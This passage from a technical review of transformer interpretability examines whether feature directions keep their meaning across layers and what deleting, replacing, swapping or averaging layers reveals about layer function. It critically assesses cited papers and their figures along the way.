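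Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all Llama's layers together to follow a small change from the first layer to the last. The product had an effective rank of about 7, which they interpret to mean that only about seven of 4,096 directions survive. But effective rank measures relative size, so it will also be low if a few directions are amplified enormously and the others arrive at their original strength.

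#### Alignment between layers

Fernando and Guitchounts found that the overlap between one layer's strongest output directions and the directions the next layer is most sensitive to was at or near chance. Aubry and colleagues found strong "coupling" between layers in trained models and none in untrained ones, but they compared different things. Coupling in their test means that the directions one layer reads and writes most strongly also nearly describe what another layer does, so the two layers read similar directions and write similar directions. This can be true even if the directions they write are unrelated to the directions they read.

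Coupling is some of the better evidence that different layers use the stream in similar ways, and it was stronger in models with higher benchmark scores. Aubry and colleagues also offer it as an explanation for the state's exponential growth. If every layer amplified the same directions and wrote back into them, the state would grow by a constant factor at each layer. But this requires a layer's input and output directions to match, and the overlaps below 0.20 suggest that they mostly do not.

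Alignment may also depend on the design of the MLP. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* (2026) followed six models through training. Early in training, the main directions of the MLPs in neighbouring layers became aligned, starting near the output and spreading towards the input. Pythia and BLOOM kept this alignment, while OLMo-2 and TinyLlama gradually lost it. Pythia and BLOOM use GELU, a nonlinear function applied to each hidden value separately. The other two use SwiGLU, which multiplies each hidden value by a gate computed from the same input. The paper attributes the difference to the activation function, but these model families also differ in their data and other design choices, so the explanation needs a test in which only the activation function changes. If the explanation is right, results from GPT-2 and Pythia may overstate the alignment between neighbouring layers in newer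 models, most of which use gated MLPs.

### Reading intermediate states as words

The logit lens, which a researcher under the name nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to a state from an earlier layer:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(h_\ell)\big)$$

The result shows what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. This only makes sense if the directions that stand for words at the output already stand for them at layer $\ell$. In practice, the readings are often sensible in late layers and mostly noise in early ones. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first corrects the state with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

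$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(h_\ell + A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Each layer has its own correction, trained to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens could do better because features lie in different directions at each layer and $A_\ell$ translates between them, but there are other possible reasons, and there is good evidence for two of them.

The tuned lens's correction may only add a constant. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the lenses in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the matrix part of the tuned lens did almost nothing in the first third of the model, where removing the constant $b_\ell$ made its readings nearly identical to those of the logit lens. Because the constant is the same for every text, it can improve the average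 prediction without using any information from the state. The tuned lens's advantage in these layers is therefore not evidence that directions have turned.

The tuned lens may also do some of the model's remaining computation, since it is trained to predict the final answer from any available clue. On a prompt where Claude had to get from "Mars" to "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. A different lens by Gurnee and colleagues gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" with increasing depth.

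The logit lens often fails because the answer is not in the stream yet. In Oskin's 12-layer models, the logit lens settled on the final prediction at about layer 9 on average, and only at the last layer for 39% of tokens. To test whether the answer was already present in another direction that later layers turned towards the output, Oskin fitted the best rotation from the states at layer 8 to those at layer 11. The rotation explained only 38% of the change, and 64% of the resulting state was new content that no rotation of the old state could supply, with the last few MLPs writing almost all of the answer.

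Oskin also suggests why intermediate content stays away from the output directions. Attention averages vectors from many tokens, so if those vectors contained word predictions, averaging would blur the predictions together. Rotating these vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions raised the loss 64 times as much as rotating them 10 degrees in a random direction. Without the averaging, both rotations raised the loss by about the same amount.

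### A narrow set of word directions

The lens that found "Mars" replaces the tuned lens's trained correction with an average Jacobian. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in the state affects the final states of the same token and all later ones, and averaged over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

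Here $t$ is the position of the changed token and $t'$ is the position of the affected token. The reading is $\text{softmax}(W_U N(J_\ell h_\ell))$, which reduces to the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. These directions also mattered more to the model's computation than those from the other two lenses. On prompts that require several steps of reasoning, removing the direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

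These word directions carry recognisable content from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones switch to the next token. The lens might simply fail in early layers, so Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use it. They blended the embeddings of two countries in a sentence and recorded where the state lay between the two unblended cases. In early layers, the state moved smoothly as the proportions of the blend changed. From about 38% onwards, it jumped from near one country to near the other, so the model's processing does seem to change at that depth.

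Only about 25 word directions are active at any moment, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance of the states, but they strongly influence what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept into a part made of word directions, which held 6% to 7% of its variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped parts of the vector for its choice with those of another item. Swapping only the word-direction parts put the new item in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainders, scaled to the same size. MLPs in the middle of the model also amplified word directions by up to about ten times as much as random directions.

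The logit lens uses the same output directions at every layer, so the cosine between the two lenses' directions for a word shows how far the other lens's direction is from the word's output direction. The average cosine is close to zero in the first third of the model, rises to around 0.7 by 58% of the depth, and approaches 1 in the last few layers. Over the last 40% of the model, a word's direction is therefore within roughly 45 degrees of its output direction on average.

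Gurnee and colleagues also used CKA to compare the whole set of word directions between layers and found a long block of similar layers in the middle. Because CKA ignores rotation, this result shows that the words keep their positions relative to each other, though the whole set may still rotate. The directions therefore keep their role from 38% to 92% of depth, but anyone using them still has to calculate them separately for each layer.

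### One dictionary for all layers

Most features are not words that the model might say, and researchers look for them with sparse autoencoders, the tool that McCann used to compare models. In the version that Lawson and colleagues used, the encoder's output $z$ and the rebuilt state $\hat h$ are

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

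TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Each number in $z$ is a latent, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its feature direction. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Because only a few latents can be active at once, each often represents something a person can recognise.

Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer. Lawson and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on states from all layers of a model. It had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, with 32 latents active at a time, and it reconstructed states about as well as separate autoencoders. If a layer writes a feature to the stream and the feature stays there, the feature's latent should become active at that layer and remain active in later layers.

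For a single token, a latent was often active at only one layer, but the layer varied from token to token. Lawson and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over the layers. Over ten million tokens, the average latent's spread was 54% to 88% of the spread for all latents taken together, depending on the model. For a single token, a latent's spread was only about 1% to 10% of its spread over all the tokens.

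The wide spread of latents across layers, measured over many tokens, is modest evidence that directions keep their meaning. The dictionary had room for separate latents for every layer, yet training mostly produced latents that are active at several layers. But the spread isn't enough to tell whether a latent stands for the same property at each of those layers.

There are at least three possible reasons why a latent is active at only a few layers for a single token. A later layer may have erased the feature, a later layer may have turned it to another direction, or the feature may be unchanged but too small to be among the 32 largest latents, which are the only ones the autoencoder keeps. The third can happen because the autoencoder rescales every state to a standard size. The residual stream grows with depth, so a feature that keeps its length becomes smaller after rescaling.

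Lawson and colleagues tested the second explanation by applying the tuned lens's correction at each layer before the encoder, expecting this to keep latents active over more layers. The spread increased somewhat for single tokens, but over many tokens it fell to between 37% and 41%. So either turning is not the main reason latents switch off, or the tuned lens does not undo it. The second possibility is quite likely if the matrix does as little in the early layers of Pythia as it does in Claude.

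When each layer has its own autoencoder, features must be matched across layers, and Lawson and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward way to do this automatically. Matching features by the cosine similarity of their directions assumes that a feature keeps its direction across layers, which is the question being studied. Matching them by the tokens on which they are active avoids this assumption, but it can pair a feature with a different one that a later layer computes from it. Even when autoencoders learn similar directions, this may not mean that the underlying features are shared. McCann's autoencoders for separately trained models had closely matching directions, possibly because the autoencoders all began training from the same random values.

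### How far concept directions turn

A simpler way to find a direction for a chosen concept is to take the mean state over texts that express it and subtract the mean over texts that don't. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) did this at every layer of 35 models for seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and causation, and measured how well the two groups of texts separated. The separation often rose and fell several times with depth, so a concept may not form at a single layer. Henry's method counts every rise between two dips as a zone, however small, and some of these may be noise. The revised paper withdraws several earlier claims and reports that tests did not support a prediction that the middle of a zone would be the best place to intervene.

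According to a companion study that Henry cites, a concept's direction keeps rotating inside a zone and settles only after the zone ends. A direction taken from the layer with the best separation may therefore still be changing. Henry also mentions a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which 171 emotion directions kept a stable arrangement from the early-middle layers to the late ones. As with CKA, the arrangement could look stable even if all the directions rotated together.

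In Oskin's models, token states and concept directions turned together, by about 29 degrees per layer. Oskin fitted a rotation between neighbouring layers using about 250,000 ordinary token states, without reference to any concept. That rotation explained 93% of the variance in the concept directions at the next layer, compared with 76% when assuming the directions stay the same. Rotations fitted on different texts agreed almost completely. A probe from one layer still picks up about 87% of a concept's strength at the next, since the cosine of 29 degrees is 0.87.

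How far a direction turns over several layers depends on whether the successive turns go the same way. If they do, the direction is almost perpendicular to its starting point after three layers. If the turns are unrelated, the cosines roughly multiply, so the cosine with the original direction is about 0.67 after three layers and 0.51 after five. In either case, a probe trained at the start of such a model would be of little use near its end.

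This is compatible with Oskin's finding that a rotation explains little of how the answer forms, because the concept directions can turn together while the layers add new content to the stream. From layer 1 to layer 6, the states grew by a factor of 1.59, and 81% of the resulting state was new.

### Which meanings hold, and where

States at different depths of a trained transformer do not literally have the same distribution, because they keep growing. Layers normalise their input, though, so for moving layers it matters only whether the distributions match once length is ignored. They roughly match between adjacent layers in the middle of a model. The first few layers and the last one differ even from the layers next to them. Middle layers that are far apart also differ, because the states' nearest neighbours change between them, which no rotation could undo.

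A feature direction keeps approximately the same meaning over a short distance, probably a few layers. The best estimate is that directions turn by 29 degrees per layer, based on small 12-layer models. Directions in deeper models may turn less at each layer, since neighbouring states are more alike in larger models, but that is a guess. Over long distances, meaning holds best for the word directions in roughly the last 40% of Claude's layers, which stay within about 45 degrees of the output directions and make up a small part of the stream. For most other features, it isn't safe to assume that a direction from an early layer means the same thing in a late one.

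Neither result settles whether layers can read each other's outputs. A layer might still write a useful update when its input has rotated by 30 degrees, or a harmful one when its input has hardly changed. Testing this requires removing layers or running them out of order.

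## Deleting, replacing and swapping layers

Take a model whose four layers run in the order 1-2-3-4, and let $h$ be the state after layer 1. There are four common ways to alter layers 2 and 3. Each changes the state that reaches layer 4 and tests something different.

| Intervention | Order | State that reaches layer 4 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1-2-3-4 | $h + g_2(h) + g_3(h + g_2(h))$ | |
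| Deletion | 1-3-4 | $h + g_3(h)$ | Does the model need layer 2? |
| Replacement | 1-2-2-4 | $h + g_2(h) + g_2(h + g_2(h))$ | Can layer 2 do layer 3's job? |
| Swap | 1-3-2-4 | $h + g_3(h) + g_2(h + g_3(h))$ | Does the order matter? |
| Averaging | 1-m-m-4 | $h + g_m(h) + g_m(h + g_m(h))$ | Are the parameters compatible? |

In the last row, m is a new layer in which each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in layers 2 and 3. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments below involve no further training, so the other layers cannot adapt to the change.

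### Needed for what?

Deletion is the oldest of these methods. Veit and colleagues used it on image classifiers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues found that they could delete up to half of a language model's layers and, with a small amount of fine-tuning to repair the damage, keep its scores on question-answering benchmarks from falling much.

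How much removing a layer hurts performance depends on the task. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that skipping layers beyond layer 25 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, made little difference to accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Garcia deleted layer 32 of the same model and found that perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 11.2%. These results can both be right, because a multiple-choice answer only has to remain more probable than the other options, whereas perplexity depends on the exact probability of every token. Both studies found large effects at layer 6. Skipping or repeating a block of layers that includes it made accuracy collapse in the first study, and deleting it raised perplexity by 73.9% in the second.

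A layer that looks dispensable by one measure can matter by another. Deleting layer 17 of Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by only 2.5% and left accuracy at about 63% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. But accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, fell from 66.2% to 49.6%.

Deleting several layers together can also raise perplexity by more than the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which sum to 17.0%. Deleting all three raised it by 22.3%. A model may be able to do without a layer only if certain others remain.

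### The same job, or any order

Replacement and swap are easy to confuse because in both cases a layer runs in a position it wasn't trained for. Suppose layer 2 adds $(1, 0)$ to the state and layer 3 adds $(0, 1)$, whatever their inputs. The intact model then turns $(3, 3)$ into $(4, 4)$.

- Swapping the layers still gives $(4, 4)$.
- Deleting layer 2 gives $(3, 4)$, which is off by 1.
- Replacing layer 3 with a copy of layer 2 gives $(5, 3)$, which is off by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

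The order of these two layers does not matter at all, but neither can replace the other. Replacing one with a copy of the other is even worse than deleting it, because the model loses one update and applies the other layer twice. Two layers that compute exactly the same function can always be swapped without changing anything, but being able to swap two layers does not show that they compute the same function.

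A swap is also two replacements at once, since layer 3's weights go into place 2 and layer 2's weights into place 3. The first change adds roughly $g_3 - g_2$ to the stream and the second adds roughly $g_2 - g_3$, so for neighbouring layers most of the error cancels. The remaining error arises because each layer's update depends on whether the other's has already been added to the stream. If the swapped layers are further apart, the layers between them read the stream after the first error is added but before the second cancels it. A swap should therefore lose its advantage over replacement as the distance grows.

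In trained models, too, replacing layers with copies does more damage than reordering them. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) replaced a growing block of middle layers in the 32-layer Llama2-7B with copies of layer 16. Benchmark scores quickly fell to the level of random guessing. Deleting the same layers did less damage, and running them in a random order did much less. The ranking was the same for BERT-Large. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers have different functions.

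The comparison with deletion suggests a slightly narrower reading. Deletion removes the same layers without putting anything in their place, so the extra damage from replacement must come from the surplus copies, each of which adds a similar update to the stream. The layers' states support this. With five layers deleted, the pattern of similarity between the remaining layers' states looked normal, but when copies of the centre layer replaced those five, the states drifted apart from layer to layer. Replacing a single layer with one copy is a milder test.

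### Distances between pairs of layers

Garcia, an independent researcher, made the most systematic comparison of the two tests. Let $p$ be the original model's next-token probabilities, $p_{i\leftarrow j}$ those after layer $j$'s weights replace layer $i$'s, and $p_{i\leftrightarrow j}$ those after a swap. The two distances are output KLs averaged over a set of test texts $x$:

$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j) = \max\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftarrow j}),\ \ \mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{j\leftarrow i})\Big)$$

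$$d_{\text{swap}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j})$$

Replacement has two directions, because layer 5 may do well in layer 4's place while layer 4 does badly in layer 5's. The maximum keeps the worse result. A swap has only one outcome and needs no maximum. (The original paper uses the name "swap-KL" for both distances, which makes it easy to misread.)

The fullest results are for replacement in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, numbered from 0 to 23. Garcia tested all 276 pairs of layers on 100 texts of 128 tokens each. The distance was below 0.05 nats for 18 pairs and below 0.10 for 98. Nine of the ten closest pairs were within layers 4 to 8. The distance was above 2.0 for every pair that included the first or last layer.

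The thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10 are Garcia's own choice. Layers 4 and 6 count as strongly similar because their mean is 0.042, but they reached 1.00 on one text. The closest neighbours also depend on the texts used. On 500 short Wikipedia passages, they were layers 1 and 2 instead of 4 and 5, although the overall ranking changed little.

Some of the figures contradict each other. The paper states that every pair of neighbours except layers 0 and 1 was below 0.10, which cannot be true if all pairs with layer 23 were above 2.0. It also gives the average over both directions for layers 4 and 5 as 0.001, but if the worse direction is 0.036, the average must be at least 0.018. The published confidence intervals are for the reported average, so they don't show how precise the main distances are.

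A low replacement distance may also have a duller explanation than a shared job. If a layer contributes little, almost any other layer that contributes little can take its place. The way to check is to compare replacement with deletion, and for the closest pair in GPT-2 Medium the result is not encouraging:

| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.19 | |
| Layer 5 deleted | 20.17 | 5.1% |
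| Layer 5 in both places | 20.25 | 5.5% |
| Layer 4 in both places | 20.45 | 6.6% |

Replacing layer 5 with layer 4 was slightly worse than deleting layer 5, though it should have been better if layer 4 could do the same job. The distance of 0.036 shows that the model tolerates the change, but not that the two layers compute the same thing.

In several newer models the two distances differ. The tests covered all pairs of layers up to three apart in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen3-8B, but only neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

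| Model | Pairs | Lowest replacement distance | Pairs below 0.10 | Lowest swap distance | Pairs below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 66 | 0.096 | 3 | 0.023 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 0.005 | 27 | 0.001 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 102 | 0.171 | 0 | 0.056 | 18 |

By Garcia's threshold, no layer in Qwen can replace another nearby, but 18 pairs can be swapped. Layers 25 and 26 have a swap distance of 0.056 and a replacement distance of 0.334. One would expect this if the layers perform different functions but don't have to run in a strict order.

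Part of the difference comes from defining replacement distance as the maximum of the two directions. Garcia calls this choice conservative, but it raises only the replacement distance. Over Qwen's neighbouring pairs, the mean replacement distance is 1.13 with the maximum and 0.75 with the average. The definition can't fully explain the gap for layers 25 and 26, because even if the distance in one direction were zero, the average would still be 0.167.

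GPT-2 does not fit the pattern. Garcia reports that both tests give about 0.036 for GPT-2, although the cancelling errors should make swapping neighbouring layers less damaging. The paper doesn't give a full set of swap distances for this model, so it's hard to tell how general the agreement is.

### Distance between layers, training and positional encoding

The distance between the layers has the clearest effect in the data. The table shows the swap distance divided by the replacement distance, so a value below 1 means swapping did less damage than replacing. The first two rows are 16-layer models with 152 million parameters that Garcia trained for this purpose.

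| Model | 1 apart | 2 apart | 3 apart | 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152M, absolute positions (median) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| 152M, rotary positions (median) | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3-8B (mean) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.98 | not tested |

Swapping loses its advantage when the layers are about three apart, as expected from the argument about cancelling errors. Swapping distant layers also disturbs more of the order, because swapping neighbours reverses only one pair of layers, while swapping layers three apart reverses five. The values above 1 contradict the paper's claim that a swap did no more damage than a replacement in any model or pair. In the 152M model with absolute positions, the swap distance averaged 3.42 nats over all tested pairs, and the replacement distance averaged 2.58.

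To see when the gap appears, Garcia subtracted the swap distance from the replacement distance for every pair of neighbouring layers in two Pythia models at five points in training. In Pythia-410M the mean gap rose from 0.035 nats before training to 0.263 at the end. In Pythia-1.4B it rose from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily. A few pairs account for much of the increase. The larger model ended with a higher mean gap than the smaller one but a lower median, 0.067 against 0.148.

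A growing difference in nats need not mean that layers become more specialised while their order remains unimportant. An untrained model's predictions depend little on any of its layers, so both distances start out small and have room to grow. Similarly, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, 2026) found attention sublayers to be redundant throughout training and even in randomly initialised models. The ratio of the two distances would be a better guide. In Garcia's own 24-layer models, the ratio averaged over all pairs rose from about 0.37 after 2,000 training steps to about 0.60 after 10,000, so the relative advantage of swapping shrank. Those models had about 100 million parameters and short training runs, so Pythia might behave differently, but the claim that training widens the gap holds only for the absolute difference.

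At first, rotary positional encoding seemed a likely cause of the gap, because the two tests agreed in GPT-2 but diverged in Pythia and Qwen. Positional encoding is how a model represents the order of tokens. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the embedding. Pythia, Llama and Qwen use rotary encoding, which rotates vectors inside every attention sublayer by an angle that depends on the token's position.

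Garcia tested this by training pairs of models, with 17.6 to 152 million parameters, that differed only in their positional encoding. In the largest pair, trained on two billion tokens, the mean ratio over all tested layer pairs was 1.24 with absolute positions and 1.26 with rotary ones. Both models showed the same increase with distance. This is good evidence that the gap doesn't require rotary encoding. Encoding may still affect the gap's size, because the ratio for neighbouring layers was lower in the rotary model (0.35 against 0.56).

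A second experiment switched off the rotation in Qwen3-8B after training. The gap persisted in 12 neighbouring pairs and grew in 10 of them, and the mean ratio fell from 0.304 to 0.259. Garcia gives this a p-value below 0.01, but 10 out of 12 corresponds to about 0.02 in a one-sided sign test. More importantly, switching off the rotation changed the model's output by 2.5 nats on average, so the test compares layers in a badly damaged model. It also cannot show whether rotary encoding shaped the layers during training, so the models trained from scratch are stronger evidence.

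### Why averaging fails

Unlike the other operations, averaging depends on how a layer stores its function as well as on what the function is. Garcia averaged layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the closest pair by replacement distance, and perplexity rose by 677%. When the averaged layer ran in both positions, the output KL was 1.85, about 51 times the replacement distance.

This could happen even if the two layers computed exactly the same function. For example, two MLPs might have the same two hidden neurons, one detecting plurals and the other the past tense, but in opposite order. Their outputs would be identical, but averaging their weights would produce two identical neurons that each respond to a blend of plurals and past tense.

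Attention has a similar freedom. A head's attention weights depend on the product of its query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$, and for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$W_Q^\top W_K = (M W_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K)$$

so infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same result. (Rotary encoding restricts the choice of $M$, but GPT-2 doesn't use it.) *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) takes these freedoms into account when it aligns separately trained models.

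The same correction is possible inside one model. Verma, Murray and Duh (2025), in *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, recorded the activity of the hidden neurons in several neighbouring MLPs and computed the correlation $C(j,k)$ between neuron $j$ in one MLP and neuron $k$ in another. They then chose the reordering $\pi$ that made the matched neurons as similar as possible:

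$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_j C(j, \pi(j))$$

After reordering, they averaged the MLPs and replaced each of them with the average. In GPT-2 Large, they could remove a third of the MLPs this way, which raised perplexity by about one point. Merging consistently worked better with the reordering than without it, especially when they merged many MLPs. They also fine-tuned the merged model for up to 100,000 steps, which Garcia did not do, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, if a model fails after two layers' unaligned weights are averaged, that is poor evidence that the layers have different functions.

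Verma and colleagues also compared the outputs of sublayers within a model and found groups of MLPs with very similar outputs, but no such groups among the attention sublayers. Any overlap in function between layers may therefore be limited to their MLPs. Tests that move whole layers cannot separate the effects of the MLPs from those of attention.

### Choosing layers to delete

Garcia's practical aim was to find layers that can be deleted from a model. The stated rule scores each layer by its smallest distance to any other layer, then deletes the lowest-scoring layers, skipping any next to one already chosen. The justification for swap distance is that two layers that can trade places must contribute almost independently. That inference needs its own argument, and even if it holds, independence does not make a layer unnecessary. In the example with $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the two updates are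 fully independent, and deleting either layer removes its entire update.

The results for deleting three layers, measured by perplexity on 5,000 words of Wikipedia text, were as follows.

| How the layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Swap distance | +10.2% (15, 17, 20) | +40.3% (24, 25, 26) |
| Swap distance, spread out | +15.3% (17, 21, 26) | not reported |
| Replacement distance | +48.1% (28, 31, 32) | +39.1% (9, 10, 11) |
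| Trial deletions, one after another | +11.2% (17, 18, 19) | +28.3% (10, 11, 25) |
| At random | +17.2% (10, 20, 25) | +40.4% (14, 19, 22) |

The main result is the contrast between increases of 10.2% and 48.1% in Qwen. The difference between these two sets of layers is real, because their confidence intervals do not overlap and the increases on film reviews were 12.0% and 32.5%. But the 10.2% comes from a version of the method that picked only from a cluster of similar layers. The random choice was also nearly as good as the spread-out version and far better than the layers attributed to replacement distance. In Llama, random layers did as well as the layers chosen by either test.

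It is also unclear how these layers were chosen from the distances. In Qwen, the closest pair by replacement was 15 and 17, so one of those should have been deleted first under the stated rule. The closest pair by swap was 25 and 26. Yet the first layer deleted was 32 for replacement and 17 for swap, so the layer attributed to the swap test is one that the replacement test should have picked. In Llama, both tests led to the deletion of three adjacent layers, which the rule forbids. The figures may come from an earlier set of measurements or from a different rule. Until that is settled, the 48.1% is weak evidence against replacement distance as a guide to which layers to delete.

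Garcia checked more directly whether pairs with a low distance contain a layer that can be deleted with little damage to the model. For each pair, Garcia took the damage from deleting whichever layer did less harm when removed, then computed the rank correlation between that damage and the pair's distance. The correlation should be positive if the distances are useful.

| Model | Replacement distance | Swap distance |
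|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.229 | not reported |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.636 | 0.477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.624 |

For GPT-2 Medium, the paper reports a correlation of −0.229 and says that lower distances go with lower costs, but a negative correlation means the opposite. Either the sign is a mistake or larger distances do go with slightly lower costs in that model. The scoring alone might produce a negative correlation, because a pair made up of the first layer and a middle layer has a very large distance but is given the low cost of the middle layer. The very small p-value is not reliable, because it was calculated as if the 276 pairs were independent, when they come from only 24 layers.

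In the other two models, both correlations are positive and replacement distance has the higher correlation, the reverse of what the three-layer deletions in Qwen suggest. Trial deletions, which repeatedly delete the layer whose removal does the least harm at that point, had mixed results against the two distances. With three layers deleted, they did slightly worse than swap distance in Qwen and clearly better than both distances in Llama. With five layers deleted from Pythia-1.4B, they raised perplexity by 659%, compared with 378% for swap distance. Removing the least harmful layer each time does not guarantee the least harmful set. The simplest way to find out whether a model needs a particular layer, though, is to delete it and measure the damage.

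## What happens when trained models run their layers out of order

Swapping two neighbouring layers barely changes a model's layer order. Shuffling ten layers reverses the order of about half of their 45 pairs and moves some layers far from their trained positions. Researchers have tried both, first on image classifiers and later on language models with up to about 8 billion parameters.

### A shuffled image classifier

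Veit and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2016, on their 110-layer image classifier. After training, they exchanged randomly chosen pairs of its 54 blocks and recorded the error rate. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau. If $D$ of the pairs among $n$ blocks now run in the opposite order, then

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{4D}{n(n-1)}$$

The value of $\tau$ is 1 for the original order, −1 for the exact reverse, and 0 on average for a random order. Five blocks in the order 1-3-2-4-5 have one reversed pair, so $\tau = 1 - 4/20 = 0.8$.

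The error rose smoothly as tau fell. Veit and colleagues took this as support for the ensemble reading, because a shuffle removes some of the network's paths, adds others that never occurred in training, and leaves the rest intact. But the error would also rise smoothly if each misplaced block added a small error. The shuffles were also fairly mild, because only blocks with matching dimensions could trade places and the blocks that shrink the image stayed where they were, so no block moved to a stage with a different resolution.

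The order of the layers still affects how well such a network predicts. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (2026) describes a method for putting the blocks of a 48-block residual network back in order, given its scattered layers and 10,000 data points. The last step repairs the sequence using the prediction error, which can only help if the error is lower near the right order.

### Swapping neighbours in language models

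In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) swapped each layer with the next one in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which ranged from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they also deleted layers one at a time. On a million tokens of varied text, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original top-1 predictions. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

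The 72% to 95% range cannot include the first layer, where both changes were catastrophic in every model. The altered models spread their probability thinly over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding that converts raw token vectors into the form every later layer uses. If the second layer runs first, it gets vectors unlike any it received in training. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful as changing the first layer in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

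#### What a swapped layer writes

Lad and colleagues also looked at what the swapped layers added to the residual stream in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B. They used cosine similarity to compare the output of each moved attention sublayer or MLP with its own output in the usual position and with the output of the sublayer whose place it had taken.

When layers ran out of order, their outputs mostly stayed similar to their usual ones. But before the model's midpoint, a moved MLP's output was even more similar to that of the MLP it had displaced than to its own usual output. Past the midpoint, moved MLPs kept producing much the same output as before, which was nearly orthogonal to their neighbours' outputs.

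A swap may therefore be harmless for two different reasons. Before the midpoint, two MLPs may partly exchange functions, so that whichever runs first performs the computation needed next. After the midpoint, each may perform its own function regardless of position, so the sum of their outputs is about the same. Output KL doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters for describing a layer on its own, because what a layer does depends on where it runs only in the first case.

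Attention sublayers behaved less uniformly. In the later half of Pythia, they became more sensitive to their position, whereas in GPT-2 XL they became more redundant. These measurements are cosines, so they also don't capture changes in the length of an update.

#### Four proposed stages

From the swaps, the deletions and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages.

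| Stage | Where | Proposed work | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Joining tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to the nearest tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Building features of meaning | Probes for the sense of a word improve until the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | From the midpoint on | Turning features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, with a peak at about 85% of depth |
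| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Removing unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The boundaries between stages are approximate, and a layer can take part in two stages. If the proposal is right, moving a layer within a stage should do less harm than moving it to another stage. Swapping neighbouring layers barely tests this, because almost all such swaps stay within one stage.

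### Rearranging the middle of Llama 2 and BERT

Sun and colleagues made much larger changes. They kept the first and last layers of Llama2-7B and BERT-Large in place and altered a block of layers in the middle, which they widened step by step until it covered most of the model. Llama's tests were HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), ARC (science exam questions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and LAMBADA. They rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the intact model, then took the median. From most to least harmful, the changes to Llama's middle layers were:

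1. replacing them all with copies of the centre layer
2. skipping them
3. running them in parallel on the same input and averaging the results
4. running them in reverse order
5. running them in random order, averaged over ten random orders

All of these changes except the copies lowered the score gradually as the block grew. BERT's standard tests include some fine-tuning, which gave the model a chance to adapt, so Sun and colleagues repeated the tests with BERT's own weights frozen.

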